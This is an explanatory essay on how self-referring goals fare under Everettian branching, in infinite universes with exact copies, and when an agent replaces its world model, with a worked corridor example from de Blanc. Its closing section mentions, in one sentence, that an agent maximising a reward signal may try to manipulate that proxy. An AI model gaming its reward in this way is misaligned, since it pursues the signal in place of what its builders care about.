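4. Let a full store be worth 1 and an empty one 0, and let p be the importance that her preferences give to up. The first machine is worth p and the second is worth 1 − p. These are equal, so p is one half.

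The flip is a symmetry of the electron's state, just as swapping left and right was a symmetry of the four stores. If the amplitudes were unequal, the flip would exchange them and produce a different state, so this argument would not apply.

### One third and two thirds

Deutsch deals with unequal weights by dividing the heavier branch. Suppose up has a weight of one third and down has two thirds:

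√(1/3)|up⟩ + √(2/3)|down⟩

The machine can link the electron to a second particle with three possible readings, 1, 2 and 3. Reading 1 goes with up, while readings 2 and 3 share down equally. The combined state is

√(1/3)|up⟩|1⟩ + √(1/3)|down⟩|2⟩ + √(1/3)|down⟩|3⟩

because √(2/3) divided by √2 is √(1/3). The machine now reads the second particle instead of the electron. The three readings have equal amplitudes, so the swapping argument gives each an importance of one third. Two of them mean down, so down gets two thirds. By Measurement Neutrality, it must get two thirds even if the machine measures the electron directly and never uses the second particle. The same method works for any weights that are fractions, and further steps extend it to the rest.

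Greaves accepts that the proof is valid but regards Measurement Neutrality as its weak point. The direct method seems to produce two successors and the indirect method three, so the two methods are not equivalent to Ana if she cares how many successors she has or what proportion of them have grain. Measurement Neutrality nonetheless sounds harmless, since few people care what happens inside a measuring device.

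*Summing to Uncertainty* (2026) argues that Deutsch's argument relied on two assumptions he didn't state, additivity and non-contextuality. In Ana's example, additivity lets us add one third and one third to get the importance of down, and non-contextuality means that a result keeps the same importance whatever else the machine measures alongside it. *A decision-theoretic approach to dealing with uncertainty in quantum mechanics* (2025) starts from weaker rules of choice. The Born rule follows from them when the agent knows the quantum state, but in other cases they allow imprecise probabilities.

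*The Born Rule as the Unique Refinement-Stable Induced Weight* (2026) examines, without appealing to rational choice, which weights stay consistent when we divide records of results more finely. This gives a reason to single out squared amplitudes as the weights, but Ana would still need a reason to care about her successors in proportion to those weights.

### Caring about both, or not knowing which

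Greaves thinks the weights need only measure how much Ana cares about each successor. Ana knows on Monday that both will exist. She cares about each for the reasons anyone cares about their own future, and she should care in proportion to their weights. In Greaves's example, if Ana signs a form, her spin-up successor must eat olives, which she hates, and her spin-down successor gets chocolate. If she doesn't sign, neither gets anything. If eating the olives is as bad for her as getting the chocolate is good, she should sign when the spin-down branch has more than half the weight. Her reason is that she cares more about the spin-down successor, not that she thinks she is more likely to become her.

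Sebens and Carroll (2014), in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, argue that there is real uncertainty just after the split. Decoherence in an ordinary laboratory takes less than 10⁻²⁰ seconds, while a thought takes tens of milliseconds. So for a moment there are two Anas who haven't yet registered the lamp's colour, and each can wonder which branch she is in.

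Their rule is that the division of probability shouldn't depend on the state of the surroundings. Suppose there are two branches with equal amplitudes, and two displays in each. The first display shows a heart in one branch and a diamond in the other, and the second shows a club or a spade.

| | One branch | Other branch |
|---|---|---|
| First wiring | heart, club | diamond, spade |
| Second wiring | heart, spade | diamond, club |

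Rewiring the second display shouldn't affect Ana's probability of being in a branch with a heart, so the heart-and-club branch is as probable as the heart-and-spade branch. Rewiring the first display shouldn't affect her probability of being in a branch with a spade, so the heart-and-spade branch is as probable as the diamond-and-spade branch. So the two branches under the first wiring are equally probable. Sebens and Carroll extend the argument to unequal amplitudes and recover the Born rule.

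They also combine branches with the duplicates of the previous section. Suppose the green and red branches each have weight one half, and the green branch contains two copies of Ana in matching rooms. Each copy gets her branch's full weight, and we then scale the weights to add up to 1. If the green branch instead divides into two branches with one copy in each, the copies share its weight.

| | First green copy | Second green copy | Red copy |
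|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies within the green branch | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Green branch divides in two | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Duplicating Ana within a branch therefore raises the probability of green to two thirds, but dividing the branch leaves it at one half. A selfish Ana who hasn't yet seen the lamp should care whether she is duplicated or the branch is divided, although she would feel the same in either case.

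Kent (2014) argues in *Does it Make Sense to Speak of Self-Locating Uncertainty* that the account probably can't make sense of probability in Everett's theory. One difficulty is that we can write the state before Ana sees the lamp as either one waiting Ana with two lamps or two waiting Anas with one lamp each. If there is only one waiting Ana, she has no location to be unsure of. Sebens and Carroll choose the second description because the first makes the number of Anas depend on how we divide the universe into parts. They treat this choice as reasonable but not required by the mathematics.

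Their account must also connect the successors' later judgments to the choice Ana makes on Monday. Suppose a bet costs $20 and pays $50 on a result with a weight of one half. Before looking at the result, each successor will value the bet at a net $5, so it seems sensible for Ana to accept it now. Sebens and Carroll admit that this requires a further principle, that she should choose as her successors will wish she had. Their account also fails for outcomes that leave successors no time to be uncertain about which branch they are in. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* gives the example of vacuum decay, where there is no delay between the branching and the observer's awareness of her fate.

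Greaves's account seems the better fit for a self-referring goal. Ana's wish is already about her future on Monday, and Greaves explains how to act on it without first finding a moment of ignorance. But Greaves asks Ana to accept weight as the measure of concern with little argument. She compares this to ordinary prudence. If a person is only a series of related stages, we can't give a deeper reason why one stage should care about the next, but we don't usually give up prudence because of that.

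### Counting branches

Caring about every successor equally seems fairer. Each of Ana's successors would count the same under the equal-probability rule for copies, however little weight her branch had.

Counting branches equally conflicts with what physicists observe. Suppose they repeat a measurement 100 times, and up has a weight of one tenth each time. If every measurement makes two branches, there are 2¹⁰⁰ sequences of results, and more than 99% of them contain between 35 and 65 ups. In real experiments of this kind, the number is usually close to 10. *The measure problem in no-collapse (many worlds) quantum mechanics* (2015) argues more generally that if we count observers equally, almost all of them see the Born rule fail. It also argues that nothing in the theory singles out squared amplitudes as the right measure instead, so the case for using them depends on arguments like Deutsch's.

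Under counting, irrelevant events can also change the value of a bet. In an example from Sebens and Carroll, Alice's machine measures one particle, with equal weights for up and down. If the result is up, another machine measures a second particle for Bob. Before Bob's measurement, one branch in two is a down branch. Afterwards, one in three is, although nothing has happened to Alice or her machine. If the $20 bet pays on down, its value falls from a gain of $5 to a loss of about $3.33.

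The most serious problem with the rule "care about each branch equally" is that there is no definite number of branches. The number depends on how finely we describe the world, and Wallace notes that a description with 100 branches can be replaced by a finer one with 10,000. The ratio of green branches to red ones needn't stay even roughly constant, although the total weight of each colour does, apart from tiny errors. The lack of a definite branch count rules out that rule, but it doesn't prove that Ana should care about branches in proportion to their weight, since she could reject both rules.

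David Albert, another critic, mockingly proposed a rule that doesn't require counting. Greaves suggests that we can think of a heavier branch as containing "more of" a successor, so Albert multiplies each branch's weight by the successor's body weight, since a heavier body also contains more of her. Nobody would adopt this rule, but a defender of the Born rule has to explain what is wrong with it. One answer is that it would let Ana turn a bad bet into a good one by arranging for the successor who wins to gain weight.

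Albert also objects that a rule for betting can't explain why laboratories have recorded the frequencies they have. Greaves conjectures in reply that the usual ways of testing a theory against evidence still work if it is rational to care about branches in proportion to their weight. The objection is more a reason to doubt that branches exist than a reason for Ana to treat them differently if they do.

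### Caring about how the grain is spread

Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, argues that Deutsch's proof leaves out a kind of preference that branching makes possible. If all the branches are real, Ana can care about the whole set of them, including how they compare with one another. Decision theory is a guide to pursuing what she cares about and doesn't determine what that is.

In Price's example, a shark bites off his right leg, and a clinic offers to grow a replacement by copying his left leg. He is happy to accept some risk. He then learns that the surgeons will copy his whole body and take the leg from the copy, who will wake up in another ward with no legs and a consent form that "he" signed. Price would be much less happy with this, and learning that the other ward was in a branch with very little weight wouldn't reassure him. We can ignore an unlikely victim in an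 ordinary gamble because he probably won't exist, but the victim in a low-weight branch certainly exists.

Concern for unlucky successors doesn't always conflict with the Born rule. Suppose each lamp has a weight of one half and Ana can choose among three machines.

| Machine | Sacks if green | Sacks if red | Average sacks | Average of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 10 | 10 | 10 | 3.16 |
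| Bonus | 11 | 10 | 10.5 | 3.24 |
| Gamble | 25 | 0 | 12.5 | 2.50 |

If each extra sack is worth less to her than the last, she might value a branch at the square root of the number of sacks in it. She still averages the branches by weight, but she now rejects the gamble, which would leave one successor with nothing.

The bonus machine is a better test. It leaves one successor better off than the steady machine would and the other no worse off, so any rule that scores branches separately and prefers more grain must favour it. If Ana wants her successors to have equal shares, she would choose the steady machine. Price gives a similar example in which a parent might prefer leaving $1,000 to each of seven children over leaving $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh. This preference violates one of the rules in Deutsch's proof, but it isn't obviously irrational.

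Greaves replied that sharing among children involves different people, whereas all of Ana's successors are Ana. Price answered that decision theory gives "me" no special place except as the person choosing. If he were planning the futures of a group of children and learned that he would be reincarnated as one of them, he wouldn't have to change his plan.

That answer is less convincing when the goal refers to its owner, because Ana's concern for the successors depends on their being her. But Greaves's reply doesn't fully answer Price's objection either. People care how good and bad years are spread over a single life, and many would accept a lower total to avoid a sharp contrast between the good years and the bad. Ana could care in the same way about how resources are spread across branches, even if every successor is fully her. Price has shown that rationality alone doesn't require her to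 average by weight, and Greaves's reply makes averaging a natural choice for someone who only wants each successor to have plenty.

### Goals about one branch and goals about all of them

Many self-referring goals need no change. "That my store be full", "as many sacks as possible for me" and "that I have more than Ben" each have a definite score in every branch, once "I" refers to the successor there. If Ana averages these scores by branch weight, she makes the same choices as someone who expects only one outcome and assigns probabilities by the Born rule. "Be the only one to succeed" also needs no change if it means beating Ben and the other villagers, because they are in the branch with her.

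Ana's goal needs a new rule if it means being the only one of her own successors to succeed. Suppose the machine fills the store when the result is down, as in the example with weights of one third and two thirds. If it measures the electron directly, down seems to be one branch, and the Ana there can say that she alone succeeded. If it uses the second particle, two branches have full stores, so neither Ana can say that. Her goal therefore violates Measurement Neutrality, and Deutsch's proof doesn't apply to her. She can't achieve the goal with either method, since every branch with a full store soon divides again. She could aim instead to succeed under one colour of lamp and fail under the other, but she would then be choosing which differences between branches count.

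Goals with "some" and "every" also stop being useful guides. Nearly everything physically possible happens in some branch, so even a very bad machine would satisfy "that some successor of mine have a full store", while even an excellent one would jam in some branch and fail "that every successor of mine have a full store". Ana could replace the second goal with "that at least 99.9% of the weight go to successors with full stores". Whether this goal is met has a definite answer, but it depends on all the branches together, so she can't apply it by scoring each branch and taking the average.

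The choice of goal can change what Ana does. If she lets the electron decide which vaccine she takes, she is in effect pressing Wei Dai's button C, which gave each copy a different vaccine when only one of the two worked. If she averages her successors' protection by weight, she is indifferent between this and taking vaccine A, but if she wants at least one sizeable branch with a protected successor, she should let the electron decide.

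Even an ordinary goal needs an extra rule if Ana might die in one of the branches, because centred worlds provide no score for a branch without her. If she averaged only over the branches where she survives, a machine that filled her store on green and killed her on red would score as well as one that filled it on both. Price calls this gamble "quantum Russian roulette". To reject it, Ana has to include the branch without her at its full weight and give it a low score, as she would if only one outcome could occur and she wanted to live.

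## An infinite universe with exact copies: how far does a local goal reach?

Ana's successors on other branches exist only if Everett was right about quantum mechanics. But she may also have exact copies in ordinary space, too far away for their light to have reached her. These copies would exist under any interpretation of quantum mechanics if space is infinite and matter fills it much as it does here. Some of her goals would then be ambiguous. "Save this town", for example, might concern one town or infinitely many towns exactly like it.

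### The argument for copies

George Ellis and G. B. Brundrit gave an early version of the argument in 1979. They assumed that the universe is infinite and uniform on average, and concluded that some regions should have histories very similar to ours. In *Many worlds in one* (2001), Garriga and Vilenkin went further and argued that some regions have identical histories.

1. A bounded region has finitely many distinguishable histories. Divide the space and time of the region we can observe into small cells, and sort the possible values of each physical quantity into bins. A history then specifies a bin for each quantity in each cell. In classical physics the cells and bins could be as small as we liked, so there would be no limit to the number of histories. In quantum mechanics, histories that differ too little interfere with each other and don't count as separate alternatives.
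2. There are infinitely many such regions. Garriga and Vilenkin get this from inflation, the theory that the early universe expanded extremely fast. In most versions inflation never stops everywhere, and each part where it has stopped is infinite as seen from inside.
3. Every history that obeys the exact conservation laws has some chance, p, of happening in a given region. If regions develop independently, the probability that none of n regions has that history is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. With infinitely many regions, the history happens infinitely often with probability 1.

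The number of histories is the number of bins raised to the power of the number of cells. With the smallest cells that Garriga and Vilenkin consider, there are about 10²⁴⁴ cells and at most about e^(10²⁴⁴) histories. With atom-sized cells, which they think may be more realistic, the 244 in both figures drops to less than 150.

Tegmark (2003) estimated how far away the copies are in *Parallel Universes*. A region the size of the observable universe has room for about 10¹¹⁵ protons if it isn't too hot. Each of those proton positions can be occupied or empty, so there are 2^(10¹¹⁵) arrangements, and we should expect to search about that many regions to find a match. The distance in region widths is the cube root of that number. Taking the cube root only divides the exponent by three, which makes little difference to a number this large.

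| Nearest exact match for | Distance in metres |
|---|---|
| you | 10^(10²⁹) |
| everything within 100 light years of here | 10^(10⁹¹) |
| the whole observable universe | 10^(10¹¹⁵) |

The farthest objects we can see are only about 4 × 10²⁶ metres away. Tegmark thinks your nearest copy is probably much closer than the table suggests, because planet formation and evolution produce people far more often than random arrangements of particles would.

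### What cosmology leaves open

Garriga and Vilenkin say their argument is far from a rigorous proof. *About the Infinite Repetition of Histories in Space* (2013) lists the argument's assumptions, which include infinite space, uniform matter and a finite amount of energy in each region.

Observations suggest that space is flat or very nearly flat, so it could be infinite. But Askell (2018) notes in *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics* that a flat universe can be finite if it joins up with itself, as a doughnut's surface does. Data the Planck satellite team published in 2013 didn't support this possibility, but didn't settle the matter. Space could also be finite if it has a slight curvature that we can't detect.

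Inflation is a separate reason to expect a huge universe, but we couldn't observe most of it. *Probabilistic inference in very large universes* (Azhar, Guth and Namjoo, 2026) still calls it a "striking and controversial possibility" that we live in a small part of a much larger universe whose physics varies from region to region. Tegmark's argument for copies requires the universe to be that large, but doesn't require its physics to vary. He reports that the density of matter varies by about one part in 100,000 on the largest scales we can observe, and his estimate assumes that matter is just as uniform beyond them.

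How exact the copies are depends on the bins. Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin, in *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*, call the copies qualitative duplicates, since differences finer than the bins don't make separate histories. Someone who thinks physical quantities have precise values anyway will say the copies only match extremely closely. The remaining differences could matter to a follower of Leibniz, but Ana couldn't detect them.

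A large enough finite universe could also contain copies. Totals and proportions would then be ordinary numbers, and most of the difficulties below would disappear.

### Copies without a symmetry

An endless road with a grain store every mile shows the kind of likeness the argument provides. Each store is filled if a fair coin lands heads and left empty otherwise. Any stretch of ten stores matches about one in 1,000 other stretches of ten, and any stretch of twenty matches about one in a million. Because the road is endless, every finite stretch has infinitely many copies, but the nearest copy is usually farther away for longer stretches, as in Tegmark's table.

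Yet the road as a whole almost certainly has no symmetry. Sliding it five miles would leave it unchanged only if every store matched the one five miles further on. The probability that the first n stores all match is 1/2ⁿ, which falls to zero as n grows. The same goes for sliding it any other distance or flipping it end to end, and adding up all these zero probabilities still gives zero.

A random infinite universe has copies of Ana but almost certainly no symmetry that carries her to one of them. Any two copies have different surroundings if we look far enough, so they are duplicates but not indiscernible. Leibniz's principle could be true there, but it wouldn't give Ana a usable substitute for "this town". Any description of the town and its surroundings out to a finite distance fits infinitely many towns, so only an infinitely long description could fit hers alone.

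Tegmark points out that Ana couldn't predict her own future even if she knew the complete state of the cosmos, because she couldn't tell which of the copies was her. This puts her in the position of Lewis's gods. She can rule out most of her copies by looking at more distant stars, but infinitely many will always remain.

In one of Adams's wallpaper universes, looking further wouldn't rule out any of Ana's exact twins. On a road where full and empty stores alternate for ever, sliding everything two miles along is a symmetry, so the view is the same from every full store. If the whole history repeats this way, Ana's twins also do whatever she does.

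Knobe and colleagues draw a similar contrast with Nietzsche's idea that everything in our lives will recur infinitely often. They imagine a novelist deciding whether to work or watch television. If history recurs exactly, he will repeat his choice for ever, which seems to make it momentous. In the universe that inflation predicts, infinitely many people exactly like him make the same choice, but infinitely many others make the choice he rejects.

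### Four readings of "save this town"

Suppose a river is about to flood Ana's town. The town has a 90% chance of surviving if she opens a sluice gate and a 20% chance if she doesn't. Each cell of the table gives the result if she opens the gate, then the result if she leaves it shut. The second column assumes that half her copies open their gates whatever she does.

| What Ana wants | Random universe, copies choose independently | Random universe, copies choose as she does | Perfectly repeating universe |
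|---|---|---|---|
| This town survives | 90%, 20% | 90%, 20% | 90%, 20% |
| Every town exactly like it survives | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 90%, 20% |
| A large share of such towns survive | share of 55%, 55% | share of 90%, 20% | expected share of 90%, 20% |
| As many such towns as possible survive | infinitely many either way | infinitely many either way | 90%, 20% chance of infinitely many, otherwise none |

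In a random universe, some towns will flood whatever anyone does, so the goal that every town survive can't be met. Ana can't change the share of towns that survive by herself either, just as filling one store wouldn't change the long-run proportion of full stores on an endless road. The share depends on her choice only if her copies choose as she does. Some copies will always choose differently, so this can be only approximately true, but they make little difference if they are rare enough.

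In the repeating universe, the same thing happens in every town, so opening the gate is the best choice under all four readings. Similarly, in the matching rooms, a selfish Ana and a generous one ranked all possible outcomes the same way.

Knobe and colleagues conclude that the existence of copies should leave self-referring goals largely unaffected. Someone who wants to go jogging cares whether she herself goes, and it doesn't matter to her that infinitely many people like her will go and infinitely many won't. The same holds for concern about particular people. A father who comforts his crying daughter needn't feel that he has achieved less because infinitely many girls exactly like her are crying elsewhere. This seems right, since he can pick out his daughter by being with her and doesn't need a description that fits only her.

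Goals about uniqueness do need revising. An art collector who values a painting because nothing else in the universe is like it has a false belief. Knobe and colleagues suggest it might be enough for the painting to be unique within 10¹⁰⁰ parsecs. This revision is modest, because 10¹⁰⁰ parsecs (about 3 × 10¹¹⁶ metres) is tiny compared with Tegmark's estimate of the distance to your nearest copy.

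### What share of infinitely many?

Knobe and colleagues define the share in the table as a limit, because the number of towns and the number that survive are both infinite, so one can't simply be divided by the other. They work out the share inside a sphere and let the sphere grow. In a universe that is uniform on large scales, the share approaches the same value wherever the sphere is centred, and that value equals the quantum-mechanical probability. A selfish Ana can therefore treat 90% as both the share of gate-openers whose towns survive and her own chance of success.

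The limit depends on the order in which we count. Dorr and Arntzenius (2016), in *Self-locating Priors and Cosmological Measures*, imagine black and white houses arranged like the squares of an endless chessboard, with a person locked in each. It seems natural for each person to assign probability one half to being in a black house, and counting houses within growing spheres gives the same answer. But we could also list the houses in a repeating pattern of one black and two white. Because there are infinitely many of each color, the list could include every house exactly once, and the fraction of black houses would approach one third as we went down the list.

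Dorr and Arntzenius reject one way to avoid choosing an order, which is to require that rearranging the people never affect the probabilities. They show that the probability of being in a black house would then have to be one third, and also every other fraction between 0 and 1, unless we were certain in advance that there aren't infinitely many people. They instead favour growing spheres, because the rival lists are much more complicated, with ever longer jumps between neighbouring entries.

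Growing spheres don't always have such an advantage. Suppose an endless road has a wall across it, with houses 100 metres apart to the west and 10 kilometres apart to the east. Growing spheres give a resident a probability of 100/101 of living in the west. If we count outwards from the wall, taking one house on each side at a time, the probability is one half. Dorr and Arntzenius recommend averaging such answers, giving more weight to the simpler methods. In the four-dimensional spacetime of relativity, the closest equivalent of a sphere can contain infinitely many observers, so growing spheres can't be applied directly.

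A goal about shares has the same problem. If every western town on this road survives and every eastern one floods, the share that survives is about 99% or 50%, depending on how we count. Ana could average the two answers, but then she would be deciding what she wants as well as what to believe.

Cosmologists call the general difficulty the measure problem. In 2026, Azhar and colleagues set it aside and worked with finite universes. They defended an equal-probability rule for observers in the same subjective state, because following it maximises the expected fraction of observers who predict correctly. They expected the rule to extend to infinite universes once someone has solved the measure problem.

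*Against Self-Location* (2024) denies that pure reason supports any rule of this kind. It appeals to Bertrand's paradox, in which several natural ways of drawing a random line across a circle give different probabilities. The road with the wall is a similar case, and Dorr and Arntzenius's proposed compromise still requires judging which methods are simplest.

### When nothing changes the total

Someone who wants as many towns as possible to survive has no reason to open the gate in a random universe, because adding one town to infinitely many still leaves infinitely many. Nick Bostrom calls this problem "infinitarian paralysis" in *Infinite Ethics*. *Infinities In Ethics* gives the example of saving the whales when there will be infinitely many whales either way.

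Garriga and Vilenkin reach a similar conclusion about a plan to preserve our legacy by sending messages into newly inflating regions. They call the plan pointless because infinitely many such messages will arrive anyway, some produced by chance. That follows if we want such messages to exist, but not if we want someone to read ours.

*Infinities In Ethics* groups the possible remedies by whether they change what we count, how we add it up, or how the result guides our choices. For example, we could give distant towns less weight so that the total becomes finite. But the weights would then depend on where the agent is. Ana and her copies would each care most about the towns near them, so this remedy would turn an impartial goal into a self-referring one.

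We could also judge an act only by what it changes. Knobe and colleagues say that an agent does the right thing if she increases the total happiness of some finite group and affects nobody else. By that standard Ana should open the gate, although the universe contains infinite happiness whether or not she does.

### If swapping people never changes value

A ranking that compares worlds person by person is hard to combine with impartiality. Goodman and Lederman (2024) examine this conflict in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*. Their simplest setting has infinitely many people and only two levels of wellbeing. Suppose we label the people 1, 2, 3 and so on, in an arbitrary order, and each person is well off if their store is full.

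| World | People whose stores are full |
|---|---|
| Evens | 2, 4, 6, 8, … |
| Odds | 1, 3, 5, 7, … |
| Fours | 4, 8, 12, 16, … |

According to the Strong Pareto principle, a world is better if some people are better off in it and nobody is worse off. Evens is therefore better than Fours, since people 2, 6, 10 and so on gain and nobody loses. But according to another principle, Anonymity, rearranging who has what never changes a world's value. We can turn Evens into Fours by giving person 2's place to person 4, person 4's to person 8, person 6's to person 12 and so on, and matching up the people with empty stores in the same way. Anonymity then implies that the two worlds are equally good, which contradicts Strong Pareto.

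If every rearrangement of people counts as a symmetry, an invariant utility function satisfies Anonymity. The function must therefore give Evens and Fours the same value, although infinitely many people are better off in Evens. This problem can't arise with finitely many people, because no rearrangement turns a finite group into a smaller part of itself.

Goodman and Lederman replace Anonymity with a weaker principle, Permutation Invariance. Under this principle, if one world is at least as good as another, it must remain so when we rearrange the people in both worlds in the same way. Permutation Invariance is compatible with Strong Pareto, but together they imply that some worlds can't be ranked. The proof, which Goodman and Lederman credit to Askell, works as follows for Evens and Odds.

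1. Swap person 1 with person 2, 3 with 4, and so on. This turns Evens into Odds and Odds into Evens. If Evens were better than Odds, Odds would also have to be better than Evens, which is impossible. For the same reason, Odds can't be better.
2. Suppose they are equally good. Evens is better than Fours, so Odds is better than Fours too.
3. Now swap person 1 with 4, 3 with 8, 5 with 12, and so on, leaving 2, 6, 10 and the rest in place. This turns Odds into Fours and Fours into Odds, so Fours must be better than Odds, which contradicts step 2.

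Neither world is better, and they aren't equally good, so they are incomparable. Askell applies similar reasoning to two worlds of islands, Clement and Stormy. Three of the four people on each island are happy in Clement, but only one in four is happy in Stormy, and the two worlds share no inhabitants. Most people would prefer Clement, but Askell concludes that neither world is at least as good as the other.

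We could try to rescue the natural judgment by comparing larger and larger regions, as Dorr and Arntzenius do for probabilities. Askell objects that this can conflict with Pareto. Suppose people in one world live a mile apart, each with wellbeing 1, while in another the same people live ten miles apart, each with wellbeing 2. A 100-mile stretch has a total wellbeing of about 100 in the first world and 20 in the second, although everyone is better off in the second.

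On Askell's view, the value of a world doesn't depend only on its qualities. Evens and Fours both consist of infinitely many people with full stores and infinitely many with empty ones, and they have no qualitative differences. Evens is better only because of which people in one world are the same individuals as which people in the other. Someone who rejects haecceitism and counts Evens and Fours as the same possibility therefore can't accept this use of the Pareto principle.

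### Choosing for every copy

Ana might escape paralysis by thinking of herself as choosing for all her copies. If they are exactly like her, her choice is strong evidence of theirs, so if she opens her gate, infinitely many copies probably open theirs too. Knobe and colleagues consider this idea in a footnote about the novelist. They agree that most of his copies will probably choose as he does, but he can't cause them to, and Knobe and colleagues assume that he should consider only what he causes.

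An evidential decision theorist has a different problem. *On infinite ethics* describes someone deciding whether to donate money that would save a life or spend it on a family holiday. If all her copies choose as she does, donating means infinitely many lives saved and infinitely many holidays lost, and it isn't clear how to weigh the two.

Suppose Ana can open a sluice gate, which would raise a townsman's wellbeing by 10 but flood a farmer's field and lower the farmer's wellbeing by 1. Goodman and Lederman recommend adding up each person's gain or loss, and ranking the worlds only if the answer doesn't depend on the order of addition. If Ana's act affects only the people near her, the sum is 10 − 1 = 9, so she should open the gate. But suppose she thinks of herself as choosing for all her copies, and there are infinitely many of them. We can then add the changes in groups of one gainer and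 one loser, for a gain of 9 per group, or in groups of one gainer and twenty losers, for a loss of 10 per group. Both orders can include everyone exactly once, so the outcomes are incomparable and the ranking can't settle whether she should open the gate.

Goodman and Lederman prove that, when there are finitely many levels of wellbeing, no ranking that satisfies Strong Pareto, Permutation Invariance and a further principle called Quasi-Independence can do better. Under Quasi-Independence, if one world is at least as good as another, it remains so when we average each person's wellbeing in both worlds with their wellbeing in some third world. Someone who rejects this principle can compare any number of gainers with an equal number of losers. Each townsman gains more than any farmer loses, so opening the gates comes out better. But this rule leaves out the lists with twenty losers to each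 gainer, and impartiality between people gives no reason to prefer lists with equal numbers of gainers and losers.

Geography does provide a reason, because each farmer lives near the town that gains from his loss. An evidential reasoner could therefore choose whatever is best in each region, as long as she accepts that location can matter to value. If Ana only wants her own town to survive, she doesn't need to settle any of this, because opening the gate gives her town a better chance whether or not her copies open theirs.

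## De Blanc's corridor: carrying a goal to a new model by structure alone

Ana's goal of saving "this town" stays clear in an infinite universe because she is standing in the town. A utility function has no such connection to its object, so an agent that replaces its model of the world has to work out which states in the new model should get the old utilities. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, credits de Blanc with defining this problem and compares it to that of a devout Christian who stops believing in God, who may still want to help the poor but has to connect that goal to a new view of the world.

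De Blanc considers an easy solution in which the agent's goal depends only on its own sensor readings, since these are the same whatever model it adopts. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, works this way and always tries to maximise a reward signal. De Blanc objects that people who build agents care about the outside world, and that a reward signal is only a proxy for what they care about, which the agent may try to manipulate.

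### States, actions and readings

De Blanc's models have a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a new state, and the agent gets a sensor reading. The new state depends only on the action and the previous state, and the reading depends only on the current state, though chance can play a part in both. Two kinds of table therefore describe a model completely:

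- T(x), one for each action x, gives the probability of every next state from every current state.
- A gives the probability of every reading in every state.

Write 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one. Both models have the same actions and readings, because these belong to the agent's body. The method looks for a probabilistic map φ from new states to old ones and gives each new state s its expected old utility:

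U₁(s) = Σₜ φ(t | s) × U₀(t)

where φ(t | s) is the probability that φ gives to old state t when the new state is s. De Blanc sets three requirements for φ:

1. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how anyone has labelled their states.
2. If the models are isomorphic, which means that they have the same structure under different labels, φ should be an isomorphism. It should match the states one to one and preserve that structure.
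3. If the models are nearly isomorphic, φ should nearly be an isomorphism.

Most pairs of models have no perfect match. De Blanc therefore adds a second map, ψ, from old states to new ones, and tests how well each model can simulate the other. (He writes ψ as φ⁻¹, although it needn't be an exact inverse.) The best pair of maps minimises

Σₓ D(T₁(x) ‖ ψ T₀(x) φ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀ φ) + Σₓ D(T₀(x) ‖ φ T₁(x) ψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ ψ)

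The products run from right to left, so ψ T₀(x) φ means "translate into the old model, do x there, and translate back".

| Term | Errors it measures |
|---|---|
| Σₓ D(T₁(x) ‖ ψ T₀(x) φ) | predicting the new model's moves by way of the old model |
| D(A₁ ‖ A₀ φ) | predicting the new model's readings from the matching old states |
| Σₓ D(T₀(x) ‖ φ T₁(x) ψ) | predicting the old model's moves by way of the new model |
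| D(A₀ ‖ A₁ ψ) | predicting the old model's readings from the matching new states |

The formula in de Blanc's paper has an extra factor in each sensor term, which makes the tables the wrong size to compare. The terms above instead follow his verbal description, in which A₀ φ should be close to A₁.

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. If p is the true distribution and q the approximation, it is

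D(p ‖ q) = Σₛ p(s) ln[p(s) / q(s)]

The divergence is zero if q matches p exactly, and infinite if q rules out something that p allows. To compare whole tables, de Blanc adds up the divergences for every starting state.

### Four places that turn out to be five

A robot believes it is in a corridor with four places in a row. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. Its sensor shows whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. This goal is self-referring because each state of the model records where the robot itself is. The robot then discovers that the corridor has five places.

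De Blanc found φ and ψ by hill-climbing, which starts from random maps and keeps making small changes that lower the total. The search can get stuck at a map that no small change improves but that isn't the best overall, so he ran it ten times and kept the best result. The table gives the φ he found and the utilities that follow from it. The last two goals are additions for comparison.

| New place | Matching old place | "Stand at the right end" | "Stand one step from the right end" | "Stand as far right as possible" |
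|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 (0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 | about 2.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The robot should therefore walk to the new right end, as most people would expect. De Blanc thinks it just about plausible that the robot would stop one step short, since the corridor is longer than in the robot's old model. The sensor rules this out, because if φ matched new place 4 with old place 4, it would predict the reading "right end" at a place where the sensor detects neither end, and the divergence would be infinite.

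The middle place is harder to match. Every move in the corridor has only one possible result. For example, moving right from new place 3 always takes the robot to new place 4. Each move therefore adds −ln q to the total, where q is the probability the simulation gives the true result.

1. φ translates new place 3 into old place 2 or old place 3, with roughly equal probability.
2. Moving right in the old model leads to old place 3 or old place 4.
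3. ψ sends old place 4 to new place 5, and sends old place 3 to new place 4 with probability 0.715.

The simulation therefore gives the true result a probability of 0.503 × 0.715, or about 0.36, which adds about 1.02 to the total. Moving right from new place 4 adds nothing, because the simulation matches it exactly.

De Blanc observes that translating a state to the other model and back nearly recovers it. That is a fair description of the old model, where even the two inner places return to themselves about 85% of the time. But the new model's middle place returns to itself only 28% of the time and ends up at each of its neighbours about 36% of the time. This loss doesn't affect the robot's original goal, because both old inner places had a utility of 0. It would affect a robot that wanted to stand one step from the right end, since new place 3 would get almost half the value of success.

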